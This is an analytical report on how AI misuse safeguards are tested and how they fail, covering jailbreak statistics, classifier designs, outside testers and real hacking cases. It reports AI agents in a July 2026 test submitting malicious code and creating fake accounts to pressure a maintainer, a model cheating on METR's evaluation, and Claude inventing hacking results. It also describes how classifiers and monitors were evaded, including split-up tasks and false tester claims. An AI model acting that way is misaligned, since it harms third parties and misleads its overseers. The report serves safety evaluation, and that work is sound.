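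As with the 300 clean tries, finding no successes doesn't mean the true rate is zero. No successes in 1,000 random draws still allows a true rate of about 0.3%, which would mean 300,000 working jailbreaks among 100 million combinations. The grader also missed 23.6% of the real successes in a sample that people checked by hand. At that error rate, a combination that worked on 90% of requests would be scored as working on only about 69%, below the 75% bar. In biology the grader missed a third, so on average even a perfect bypass would fall short. The errors can't be spread that evenly, since the test did find universal jailbreaks for biology in an earlier Grok model. Still, a zero in biology is weaker evidence than a zero in hacking, where the grader missed 11.4%. The broad result holds despite these limits, because a gap of 385 to 0 is too large for grading errors to explain.

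The more serious limit is that the attacks didn't adapt to the model's responses. Timm and colleagues left out methods that do, because running them across so many requests would have cost too much. They acknowledge that such methods can work especially well against the best-defended models. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* mentions a universal jailbreak that got help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that withstood every attack in the test. Developers have reason to be wary of their own fixed tests too. Anthropic researchers found a cheaper filter design that did well on attacks kept out of its training, but they still advised testing it against people who adapt their attacks before relying on the scores.

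Even a short exchange changes how often attacks succeed. *Proprietary Problems*, by the security vendor Cisco, compares single messages with longer conversations across 15 models. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 look almost equally strong on single messages, where attacks succeeded 2.19% and 2.74% of the time. Over several messages, the rates rose to 11.16% and 24.68%. Amazon's three models did better in conversation than on single messages, so no standard correction can convert one rate into the other.

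A fixed test made of public techniques is much more informative about a developer when its model fails than when it passes. Timm and colleagues designed their test as a minimum standard for this reason. Competitors already block these attacks with methods they have described publicly, so a developer whose model fails can hardly argue that nobody knew how to stop them. Passing shows only that the developer has dealt with publicly known attacks.

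### Hours of expert work

Timing a skilled attacker who is free to adapt gets closer to the measurement required for the uplift calculation. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, drew on two years of such tests. The institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, but the effort required rose steeply in one area, biological misuse. There, its experts needed about 10 minutes to break one leading model and over 7 hours to break another released six months later, roughly 40 times as long. The resulting attacks worked about equally well.

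Part of the 40-fold difference arises because the institute's team broke the first model with a publicly known method but had to invent one for the second. The time an expert needs therefore depends on which attacks are already known as well as on the strength of the safeguards, and the same model may take less time to break next year. The times also come from specialists. The institute expects a novice would need far longer to develop a similar attack, so these figures can't be used directly in calculations about amateurs.

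Xander Davies, who works on the institute's red team, calls time to break a model "a pretty rough metric" in a talk. In *State of Jailbreaks*, he also explains why the gain in biology is little evidence of gains elsewhere. One model took his team around 5 hours to break on biological misuse and around 10 minutes on other harmful topics. The company had built extra protection, such as separate classifiers, for a narrow set of requests, and those classifiers don't check for anything outside it. The Trends Report adds that topics with few legitimate uses are easier to defend, because the developer can block them without annoying many people. That helps with nerve agents but much less with dual-use requests like the one about the web shop.

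Providers differ for a similar reason. Davies describes recent models from different companies whose safeguards took about 30 minutes and about 5 hours to get past on the same kind of request, and he attributes the difference to how much each company had invested in them. In data from a public attack competition, the institute found that a model's general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attacks (R² = 0.097). A company therefore can't point to a competitor's strong results, or to the intelligence of its own model, as evidence that its safeguards work.

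The 2026 results fit this account. Timm and colleagues' expert found 10 universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, Grok 4.5 had a similar number or more. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held up on hacking as well as on weapons, so weak protection outside biology isn't inevitable. It probably depended on where the companies chose to put the work.

### Constitutional Classifiers, 2025 and after

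Anthropic has published figures for several generations of one safeguard, so readers can follow the measures as the design changes. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the original. Anthropic wrote a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about what the model may and may not help with, and used it to generate large numbers of artificial examples. It then trained two filters on the examples, one to screen the user's request and the other to screen the model's answer while the model was writing it.

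According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the company's first Constitutional Classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. They also increased computing costs by 23.7% and refusals of harmless requests by 0.38%. Participants in a public bounty programme found one universal jailbreak. Later testers found two general weaknesses: attackers could scatter the pieces of a request through harmless material, or have the model disguise its answer so that it looked harmless to a filter that hadn't seen the question.

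Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, dealt with this by having one filter read the answer together with the request. This filter was harder to get past but took 50% more compute to run. They then split the work into two stages, with a small filter checking everything and passing suspicious conversations to a larger one. In the final version, the first stage is a probe, a simple calculation on the model's internal activity while it writes. The probe adds almost no compute because the model has already produced that activity. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to the larger filter, and the system combines the two scores.

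The researchers paid red-teamers to attack each version with eight questions about weapons. They counted an attack as a serious bypass if it got answers to more than five of them, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

| Version | Computing cost (original design = 100) | Serious bypasses per 100,000 attack queries | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for request and answer | 100 | 1.9 | 0.073% |
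| One filter reading both | 150 | 0.9 | 0.038% |
| Two filters in stages | 27.8 | 0.9 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then filter | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.050% |

The final system clearly has lower overhead, which Anthropic puts at roughly 1% when the system is applied to an earlier Claude model. The size of the drop in refusals depends on the baseline. Anthropic advertises an 87% drop, from a refusal rate of 0.38% in the 2025 paper to 0.05%. But when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design for their own comparison, its refusal rate was only 0.073%, which makes the drop about a third. Two of the intermediate versions also refused less than the final one.

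The evidence on security is weaker than the second-to-last column suggests, because red-teamers found so few serious bypasses. They found 13 in 695,000 queries against the oldest design and one in 198,000 against the newest. If the newest were no better than the oldest, we would expect about 3.7 bypasses in 198,000 queries. Assuming discoveries are random and independent, there would still be about a 12% chance of finding one or none. If it were no better than the two-stage version, which had five in 569,000, that chance would be nearly half. The newest design may well be stronger, but these tests can't establish that. The researchers also changed the questions and the bounties after the first two versions, which makes the comparison even less reliable.

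Nobody in the programme found a universal jailbreak of the final system in about 1,736 hours of attempts. If the chance of a discovery is the same in every hour, the 3/n approximation also applies to hours, and it gives an upper limit of about one universal jailbreak per 580 hours. In the invented example of 1,000 would-be attackers, the 50 patient ones have 10,000 hours between them, enough for about 17 discoveries at that rate. They would presumably be less skilled than the red-teamers, but one discovery would be enough for all the attackers if its finder shared it.

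Cunningham and colleagues note that experts outside the bounty programme soon broke the two-stage version, with a lot of effort and automated tools. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported an automated attack that produced universal jailbreaks against both Anthropic's classifiers and the filter OpenAI used on requests to GPT-5. People had previously spent more than 3,700 hours trying to break Anthropic's classifiers, with one full success. The automated attack cost about $330 to run against those classifiers.

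An assessor could report that the safeguards took 3,700 hours to beat, or that they took $330, but the $330 leaves out months of research by the institute. A researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce the attack even with the institute's help. These figures are for a very capable attacker, and Anthropic had designed the classifiers to resist less skilled ones. A developer that had stated this requirement in advance could fairly claim to have met it, at least until somebody released a version of the attack that amateurs could run. The institute has withheld the code and some details for that reason.

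### How good the help is afterwards

A bypass matters less if it makes the model's answers worse. Elaborate bypasses have this effect, which researchers call the jailbreak tax. Cunningham and colleagues measured it for two attacks on Claude Opus 4, using a set of hard science questions. The model's score fell from 74% to 49% under one attack and to 32% under the other.

Developers can't rely on the jailbreak tax, because it shrinks as models improve. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, a study from Anthropic, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly about biology. The small Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its score, while Claude Opus 4.6, thinking at maximum effort, lost 7.7%. Larger models could follow elaborate codes and instructions that smaller ones couldn't. Even when jailbroken, Opus 4.6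 beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 without a jailbreak on all five sets. That comparison matters more to an attacker than the percentage lost, because the alternative to a jailbroken strong model is usually a weaker model.

Zhu and colleagues also tested the institute's automated attack. It lowered Opus 4.6's score by only 2%, and across three protected models it got 92% to 100% of a set of 25 harmful biology prompts past the latest classifier Anthropic had deployed. Anthropic's January statement that nobody had found a universal jailbreak of its new system is therefore out of date. The researchers advise developers not to rely on the jailbreak tax in a safety case. Their tests used exam questions, though, and answering a multiple-choice question correctly is much easier than building a working weapon or carrying out a successful break-in. The UK institute similarly warns about its own results that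 a model's willingness to answer doesn't show that the answer is accurate or that a novice could use it.

### Who gets blocked by mistake

A success rate is hard to interpret without the rate of false refusals. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), an early prototype of the classifiers withstood thousands of hours of red-teaming, but it refused far too many harmless requests and took a lot of compute to run.

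A filter that wrongly blocks 0.05% of honest requests has a negligible effect on most users, but those requests can still make up most of what it blocks. Suppose a model gets 10 million requests a day, and 100 of them come from people who want to build a weapon. If the filter blocks all 100 and 0.05% of the rest, it will block about 5,000 honest requests, which is 98% of everything it blocks. That may be acceptable when the harm is a weapon, but it means a flag alone is very weak evidence that the person who triggered it meant harm.

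A refusal rate averaged over all traffic includes millions of requests for recipes and cover letters that no weapons filter would block. Mistaken refusals fall on people whose legitimate work resembles prohibited work. Cunningham and colleagues noticed that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate filters did. The problem is worse in hacking, as Campbell and colleagues found with the student defenders' requests. If a developer defends a loose filter by citing the burden on honest users, the relevant figure is the refusal rate among security professionals, not the company-wide average.

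### Long tasks and late detection

Most of these tests measure how well a model answers questions, but criminals increasingly use agents. Timm and colleagues tested no agents, so their clean results for Claude and GPT apply only to written answers. In a preliminary experiment on an agent task, Zhu and colleagues found that a selection of jailbreaks reduced Opus 4.6's performance by an average of 40%, much more than on exam questions. They suggest that small errors accumulate over many steps. If that holds up, the jailbreak tax may still offer some protection against long automated attacks, though it would probably shrink as models improve, as it did on the exam questions.

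Refusals are also harder to count. *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (2026) tested agents that operate a phone, and measured refusals both at the first step and at any point in the task. Refusals were markedly more common over the whole task, so a test of only the first reply makes these agents seem more compliant than they are. Four open models never refused. The commercial agents recognised openly malicious tasks but largely missed those whose severe harm was disguised.

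An agent may refuse only after it has done harm. Suppose it logs in to the web shop with a stolen password, copies the customer list and then declines to post it online. A test that records only the final refusal would count this as a success for the safeguards. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a set of tests for agents on long tasks, uses one grader to check whether the agent took an unsafe action and another to check whether it refused something legitimate. The first grader must cite the step where each unsafe action occurred, so an assessor can compare that step with the moment of refusal.

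Timing matters even more for monitoring. If the agent copies the customer list at step 12, a monitor that raises the alarm at step 9 can prevent the theft, while one that raises it at step 15 can only help the investigation. Both would count as detections. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) labels the point where harm begins in its simulated agent records, so early and late alarms can be told apart. In its tests, monitors also flagged a large share of users whose harmful request the agent was about to decline. A developer that reports how many users its monitors flagged may therefore be counting many cases in which the model's refusal would have been enough.

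An average detection time can also be misleading, because it leaves out anything the monitor missed. A monitor that catches 10 out of 100 thefts, each after one minute, has an average detection time of one minute even though it missed 90. The average has to be reported with the share of thefts caught, but outside a simulation nobody can calculate that share, because nobody knows how many thefts there were.

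Detection across many requests may be the best defense against automated attacks like the UK institute's. That attack took about 660,000 queries against Anthropic's classifiers, and the institute used accounts that were exempt from bans. If half of the queries had triggered the filter and the developer had closed each account after 100 alarms, the attacker would have needed 3,300 accounts. The institute thinks repeated flags would probably get an ordinary account banned, and it recommends that developers look for suspicious patterns across traffic instead of judging each exchange alone. Zhu and colleagues scored each exchange alone to get their 92% to 100%, so their result can't show whether Anthropic would have caught the attacker over hundreds of thousands of queries.

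## What outside testers find, and what they can make a developer do

A developer that tests its own safeguards also wants to sell the model, so it has a reason not to look too hard for weaknesses. Outside testers are supposed to correct for that. They often find weaknesses the developer missed, but they have little power to make it act on them.

### GPT-5.5, from invitation to publication

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026, after the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had attacked its safeguards against hacking. AISI describes its work with OpenAI and Anthropic as voluntary, so the developer can decide what to hand over. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, says AISI measured hacking ability on two versions, one close to the release version and one that refused less. Testers need a version that refuses less because a model that declines a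 task doesn't show whether it could have done it.

The ability tests showed why the safeguards mattered. GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. The same attack would take an expert about 20 hours. The institute thought the model might be able to attack a small, badly defended network on its own once someone had given it access.

OpenAI doesn't list what the institute could see during the safeguard test, but it gave the institute extensive access in an earlier exercise on biological misuse. The institute could try unreleased safeguards and models with some guardrails removed, read internal policy guidance, and follow the reasoning of the AI systems that monitor conversations. OpenAI also switched off some protections during the tests. Testers have to attack the layers separately as well as together, because if a filter blocks every attack,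 nobody learns how easily those attacks would have worked on the model alone.

OpenAI chose the malicious hacking requests that the institute used to test GPT-5.5. The institute's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that got prohibited help with all of them, including when the model worked as an agent over many turns. OpenAI doesn't say how many requests there were, so "all" could mean ten or several hundred. It had also never published how many hours its safeguards should withstand, so nobody can call six hours a pass or a fail.

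OpenAI then made several changes to the safeguards. The institute couldn't verify that the final version worked, because the copy it received had a configuration problem. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports the same events in the same order from the institute's side, so the facts seem undisputed.

An unverified fix may work, but it can also fail without anyone noticing. If the jailbreak had produced an exploit for the web shop's login page, a filter trained on that conversation might block requests about the login page but miss the same trick aimed at the checkout. The filter might also work in the laboratory but never be switched on for some customers. The people who invented the attack are best placed to try variations on it, and they need a copy of the system that matches the product on sale.

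OpenAI also ran separate campaigns with external red-teamers, and it reports that the launch version blocked every high-severity hacking jailbreak those campaigns had confirmed. It makes no such statement about the institute's jailbreak.

OpenAI's system card describes the institute's safeguard test in four sentences. OpenAI sensibly left out the method, which attackers could have copied. But it could safely have published other details that anyone judging the release would want to know, including how many requests it supplied, when it received the report, and how long the institute had for a retest.

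### GPT-5.6, where every round found a way through

OpenAI did much more testing before it released GPT-5.6 to the general public in July. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes an automated search for universal jailbreaks that used over 700,000 hours of processor time. OpenAI tried the best jailbreak it found on CyberGym, a set of hacking tasks. With blocking switched off, the model completed 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's ability. With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded on 10.0% of the tasks at first and on none after OpenAI fixed the safeguards.

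That zero applies to a single attack that OpenAI already knew about. Four private firms looked for others from 3 June, and OpenAI says it dealt with everything they found before launch. These testers could see much more than a criminal could, including the filters' verdicts in real time and the monitor's written reasoning.

The UK institute could see the same information, as well as the exact wording of OpenAI's policies. It reported jailbreaks, OpenAI improved the system, and the institute attacked again. In every round up to the launch, it found universal jailbreaks for hacking, often within hours. Some worked on long agent tasks, such as finding flaws and developing exploits, and appeared to leave the model's abilities intact. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the reported jailbreaks, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

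Blocking jailbreaks one at a time makes a model safe only if there are few left to find. Biologists have a similar problem when they estimate how many fish live in a lake, and their method could be adapted. If two teams search separately,

total ≈ (number team A finds × number team B finds) ÷ number both find

If team A finds 8 jailbreaks, team B finds 6, and 4 are on both lists, the estimated total is 12, of which the teams have found 10. If only one is on both lists, the estimated total is 48, of which they have found 13. The formula assumes that all jailbreaks are equally easy to find, but both teams will tend to find the easy ones, which makes the estimate too low. Somebody also has to decide when two jailbreaks count as the same. Even so, five outside teams attacked GPT-5.6, and readers would learn more about what remains from the overlap between their findings than from OpenAI's assurance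 that it fixed what they reported.

### Newer tests

The results for Astra, which OpenAI released in September, look much better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that four private firms again searched for jailbreaks and found none that met the criteria. To count, a jailbreak had to unlock behaviour that OpenAI's policies forbid without making the model much worse at its task. Private firms had found jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, so this is some evidence of progress.

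But OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, so the outside testers' clean result doesn't mean there was nothing to find. OpenAI made fixes and was still testing them when it published the card. Access may explain part of the difference, because much of OpenAI's internal team could read the model's private reasoning, while the card mentions only that the outside firms got feedback on blocking decisions. OpenAI also reports no safeguard test of Astra by the UK institute, which had broken the previous model in every round. Readers therefore can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better safeguards and how much from the absence of the most successful attacker.

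SecureBio, a biosecurity group, ran a narrower test of whether Astra refused the biology requests that it should refuse. Astra refused 82.9% of them, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also wrongly refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1% for Sol, so some of the extra protection came with more refusals for honest biologists.

Later in September OpenAI released two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, with the same safeguards it had described for their GPT-5.6 counterparts. The new models are better at refusing without help from filters. GPT-6 Sol refused 79.8% of a fixed set of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the filters around the new models use the same design that the institute repeatedly got past in the summer, so its results for GPT-5.6 are still relevant to products on sale.

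Outside evidence on the other large developers is harder to compare with these results, because the testers used different methods. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did better than Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in FAR.AI's tests, but FAR.AI used a fixed set of public attacks, whereas the UK institute kept attacking GPT-5.6 as OpenAI improved it.

Tests of an open-weight model also need to check whether its protections survive retraining by users. In October 2026 AISI published an assessment of open-weight protein models, whose developers can filter dangerous material out of the training data. The filtering was effective and left other abilities largely intact, but it didn't necessarily hold up under further training. Developers can fix a flaw in a hosted model for every user on the day they learn of it, but they can't repair copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Outside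 tests of open-weight models are therefore much more useful to developers before release than after.

### Releasing a model that testers have broken

By December 2025 the UK institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested, so a rule against releasing any model with a known one would have kept almost every model off the market. A workable rule has to depend on what an attacker gains from the jailbreak, and OpenAI's defence of the GPT-5.6 release focuses mainly on that gain.

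According to OpenAI, severe harm from hacking requires dozens or hundreds of turns with the model, and a refusal, a filter or an account check could stop it at each turn. In OpenAI's tests, the model couldn't carry out a whole attack on a well-defended target by itself. It was better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them, so a wide release would help defenders most while that gap lasted. OpenAI also says that GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. The institute found its jailbreaks with inside information that criminals don't have.

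The weak point in this defence is the kind of jailbreak the institute found. OpenAI worries less about a jailbreak that works for a single task, because an attacker who needs a new one for each task soon faces an impossible amount of work. A universal jailbreak that lasts through a long agent task removes most of that work. Poorly defended targets matter too. GPT-5.6 Sol completed the institute's 32-step attack in seven of ten attempts, and many dentists and web shops have networks as weak as the simulated one. OpenAI lists attacks by moderately skilled people on such targets among the threats its safeguards should prevent. It could also have served many defenders through its programme for verified users without a general release.

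A longer attack gives the safeguards more chances to catch it only to the extent that their failures at each step are independent. In a test made of deliberately difficult examples, OpenAI's monitoring system caught 80.6% of the hacking cases. If every step of an attack had a separate 80.6% chance of being caught, an attacker would get through ten steps about once in 13 million attempts (0.194^10). But if a jailbreak that fools the monitor once fools it every time, the chance of getting through all ten steps is still 19.4%. The real chance is presumably somewhere in between, but the institute's success on long tasks suggests that it is much closer to 19.4% than it would have to be for OpenAI's argument to hold.

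That leaves account bans and the systems that look for patterns across conversations. Releasing GPT-5.6 was defensible if OpenAI had good evidence that these measures would quickly stop someone using a working universal jailbreak. The system card describes the measures but gives no figure for how long they would take to stop such a person, so an outsider who accepts the structure of the argument still can't check its most important step.

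The GPT-5.5 release raises a simpler problem. OpenAI had a serious finding, a proposed fix, and a tester ready to work with it, but it launched before the tester could confirm the final version. Sending a corrected copy and allowing another day or two of attacks would probably have added little time to the months spent developing the model. OpenAI could answer that the changes made the model safer whether or not anyone checked them, and that it could repair a hosted model after launch. That answer is weakest for the kind of hacking the institute had tested, because an attacker may finish a break-in in one evening, before the repair arrives. Launching with a known universal jailbreak can be reasonable, but OpenAI has not adequately explained why it launched without checking the repair.

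### Who can stop a release

The institute had no power to hold back either model. OpenAI's leadership made both decisions, with advice from a group it appoints. Any legal duty to use outside evaluators would not in itself give them a veto. A tester can embarrass the developer, decline to vouch for the model, or refuse further work, and its findings may lead someone with more power to act.

Researchers at Amazon, whose cloud business sells access to Anthropic's models, reported the Fable 5 bypass that Anthropic later trained a classifier to block. On 12 June 2026, after that report, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and the related but more restricted Mythos 5. The order took effect at once and covered foreigners inside and outside the country, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude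 Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which users were foreigners, so it shut both models off for all customers. A briefing from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls on AI. The government lifted the order on 30 June, after Anthropic had added more safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*.

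One report had thus led, through the government, to the withdrawal of a product already on sale. The remedy was blunt, because honest customers also lost the models for more than two weeks, including security teams who used them to repair their own systems. The danger may not have justified the withdrawal. Zvi, in *GPT-5.6*, thinks the Fable 5 bypass probably wasn't a practical problem, since knowing about a weakness in some code is only part of an attack.

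The government treated OpenAI more mildly. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that the government asked the company to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. By 9 July the model was available to the public, while the UK institute still expected to find more universal jailbreaks in it. Officials may have had good reasons for treating the two companies differently, but the published findings alone don't justify it. An agreed severity scale would help, because officials could compare a tester's rating with those from earlier cases. OpenAI said in September that it was working on one with other companies. Those companies will have an interest in where the top grade begins, so outside testers should also have a say in the scale.

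### Testing without an invitation

Anyone with an account can attack a model's safeguards, and many people do so without asking. Bug bounties fall between these uninvited attacks and testing by an invited team. The developer publishes the rules, admits people who qualify, and pays only for successful attacks. A bounty, like the one Anthropic ran on its early classifiers, can attract far more attackers than an invited team contains. But the developer decides which attacks earn money. If it pays only for bypasses on biological weapons, hardly anyone will look for one on payroll fraud, so a lack of reports about payroll fraud will be little evidence that the safeguards against it work.

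Academics and security firms can choose their own subjects and publish without approval. They also attack the product that customers use, while an invited tester may get a different version, as happened with GPT-5.5. But outsiders see less of the system, so they may not know whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter, and they usually can't start until the model is on sale. Commercial security firms' figures deserve the same scrutiny as the developer's, because many of these firms sell protection against the weaknesses they announce.

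Uninvited testers also take a legal risk. Developers' terms of use commonly forbid attempts to get round safeguards, so a researcher can lose an account halfway through a study, or in principle face a lawsuit. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed authorised access. The Supreme Court narrowed the law in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), holding that someone entitled to see information doesn't exceed authorised access merely by using it for a forbidden purpose. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. Neither the ruling nor the policy fully protects someone who tests a chatbot. The policy concerns security flaws, and it isn't obvious that a model has a security flaw in the usual sense when users can get it to write ransomware. The policy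 also doesn't prevent a company from suing.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) asks developers to promise not to sue or suspend researchers who test in good faith and follow disclosure rules. Developers can easily promise not to sue, but protecting accounts is harder because a researcher trying to get ransomware out of a model looks just like a criminal doing the same. The developer has to know in advance which accounts belong to researchers, and if it also approves them, it can keep out its critics. The paper proposes that independent bodies vouch for researchers instead. That seems right, though a criminal with a university address could abuse it.

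In 2025, AISI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre examined how far the customs for reporting software flaws could apply to AI safeguards. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program typically gives the maker time to repair it, then publishes. This works because a patch usually fixes the flaw permanently. But publishing a jailbreak may help people find variations that the repair missed. If researchers never publish, however, developers are under little pressure to repair anything. One compromise is to publish the date, the severity and the developer's response on schedule but withhold the method for longer.

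### What invited testers depend on

Invited testers have permission to test, but they depend on the developer for access and future invitations. OpenAI describes its relationships with the private firms as longstanding, which helps because the testers already know its policies and can build on earlier attacks. But a firm that wants to keep the relationship also has a reason to avoid delaying launches. OpenAI doesn't name the four firms, so outsiders can't ask them whether they agree with its summary of their work. The UK institute is safer from commercial pressure because the government funds it. But it can still lose access, and OpenAI's system card presents the institute's findings on GPT-5.6 in OpenAI's words.

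A contract could remove some of this dependence by giving the tester a minimum amount of time, the right to attack the final version, and the right to publish a short summary from which the developer may remove dangerous details but change nothing else. Under such terms, the GPT-5.5 test could have ended as it did only if one side had broken the agreement.

Testers need some information that only the developer's employees have. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure how long a task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete without help. According to OpenAI, METR caught the model cheating so often that METR didn't consider the measurement reliable. It based its judgment about one major risk on other evidence, including incident reports that OpenAI had shared. An evaluator in that position has to trust the company's staff to tell it what matters.

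A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 put that trust in question. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026) that the company had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for what it called a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation found they had broken its policies on sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job, and that he was told the problem was how he had communicated with it. In a letter, the three said they feared the affair had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

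The public accounts don't settle who is right. We would need to know what the researchers passed on, what the policies allowed, and whether OpenAI had enforced them in the same way before. A company can have good reasons to restrict even a trusted evaluator's access to customer data or security details. But the dismissals may harm outside testing even if they were justified. An employee who has seen colleagues fired over messages to an evaluator will probably ask a lawyer before answering the evaluator's next question, and may decide not to volunteer anything. Written rules on what staff may tell testers, agreed with the testers beforehand, would protect both employees and the company's secrets.

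### When a test causes harm

Testing carries its own dangers, because measuring what a model can do often means removing its safeguards. During a routine hacking evaluation in July 2026, agents running on Claude Mythos 5 took what AISI calls "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". They submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person who maintained it. AISI says no harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026) notes that the test ran with internet access and without hacking safeguards.

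Nobody had asked the model to attack the project, so this was misalignment, not misuse. Still, the harm came from testing that judgments about misuse depend on, and it fell on a maintainer who had never agreed to take part. The incident is a strong reason to cut dangerous tests off from the internet, but a weaker reason to stop giving testers unguarded models, because people outside the company need those models to measure what the safeguards prevent.

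The institute has since changed the security of its test systems, and it acknowledges that work remains. OpenAI plans to give its testing partners recommended security controls for the riskier evaluations. Isolation makes a test less realistic, because testers can't see everything a model would do on the internet if they cut off its access. Isolation also costs money. If developers turn their recommendations into conditions for access, university groups may be unable to meet them, which would leave the testing to governments and a few firms the developers already know.

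## What recent hacking cases show about which protections failed

Unlike testers, who write down every attack they try on a safeguard, criminals rarely set out to record what they did. An investigator who wants to know which protection failed in a real break-in therefore has to reconstruct the attack from several people's records, each of which covers only part of it.

### Whose records to use

The developer's logs usually contain the most evidence. For a hosted model, they hold the user's requests, the model's answers, the commands an agent ran and the time of each. They also show when a monitor flagged something and when an employee looked at it, which nobody outside the company can see. But a developer knows little about what happened outside its own systems. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a report on a spying operation that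 relied on Claude, says the company could see only how the attackers used Claude. Logs can also make an attack look more successful than it was. During that operation, Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, such as by reporting passwords that didn't work. An investigator who reads in a transcript that Claude got into a server still has to check with the server's owner.

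Attackers' own computers also provide evidence, because coding agents save a history of the user's prompts on the machine where they run, and some hackers accidentally leave those files open to the internet. CloudSEK, a security company, found the complete working folder of a Chinese-speaking criminal, including tools, passwords and stolen data. The criminal had been running Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, alongside OpenAI's Codex and two open-source agents, so no single developer's logs would have shown all of the activity.

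But an exposed folder contains little about what the developer did. If an account stops appearing in the folder in May, the developer may have closed it or the hacker may have moved on. Records of the attacker's activity can also be incomplete. Cisco Talos, the threat research group of the security vendor Cisco, recovered one hacker's tools and standing instructions but none of the conversations. In another case, Talos could confirm that a model had drafted a series of manipulative emails, but not that anyone had sent them.

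Victims' records are the best evidence of the harm. A server log shows which account logged in, when, and what it copied. It is much weaker evidence of AI involvement, because an agent with a stolen password does much the same things as a person with one. Dekel and Fakterman (2026), in *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, describe campaigns in which agents used standard hacking tools but left distinctive traces. Speed is one plausible clue. The spying operation that used Claude peaked at several operations a second, faster than any person could type. Such a clue may show that an agent was involved, but not whose model it used.

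Suppose a thief uses an AI model to steal a web shop's customer list. The shop's server log shows the list leaving at 02:14, and the thief's exposed folder contains a message in which he told the model he owned the shop. An investigator with only these two records would blame the model's refusal training. But the developer's logs might also show that a monitor flagged the account at 01:50 and that nobody looked until morning. In that case, the slow review was at least as important as the refusal training.

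### A biased sample

Besides what developers miss or choose not to publish, the known cases leave out many quiet attacks, which victims are less likely to notice than noisy ones. Attempts that a refusal ended in the first minute rarely become case studies at all. (The Hugging Face break-in isn't part of this sample, because no criminal asked OpenAI's agents to do it.)

Exposed folders are also a biased sample, because they come mostly from careless people. Suppose 100 careless and 100 careful criminals use AI agents, and 10 of the careless ones and 1 of the careful ones leave a folder exposed. If 90% of the careless criminals and 30% of the careful ones get help by simply claiming permission, the true share is 60%, but the expected share among the 11 exposed folders is about 85%. Real cases are therefore much better evidence of how protections fail than of how often they fail.

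### Spies who posed as security testers

Anthropic detected the spying campaign in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to a group backed by the Chinese state. The group had used Claude Code to target roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

The group got past Claude's refusal training in two ways. Its software broke each attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning a server or testing a password, and handed them to separate copies of Claude. Each job looked legitimate by itself. The operators also told Claude they worked for security firms and were testing a client's defences. Claude then did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one sequence, it spent one to four hours finding a flaw, writing an exploit for it and exploring the network behind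 it. The human operator spent two to ten minutes reading the results and approving the attack.

Monitoring eventually caught the campaign because the activity went on for so long. Over the next ten days, Anthropic worked out the campaign's full extent and closed accounts as it found them. It warned affected organisations "as appropriate", shared information with the authorities, improved its hacking classifiers and began work on detecting autonomous attacks earlier.

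The report gives the date of detection but not the date of the first harmful request, so the ten days cover only the clean-up. Victims would care more about how long the attack had been recognisable before detection, and outsiders can't work that out.

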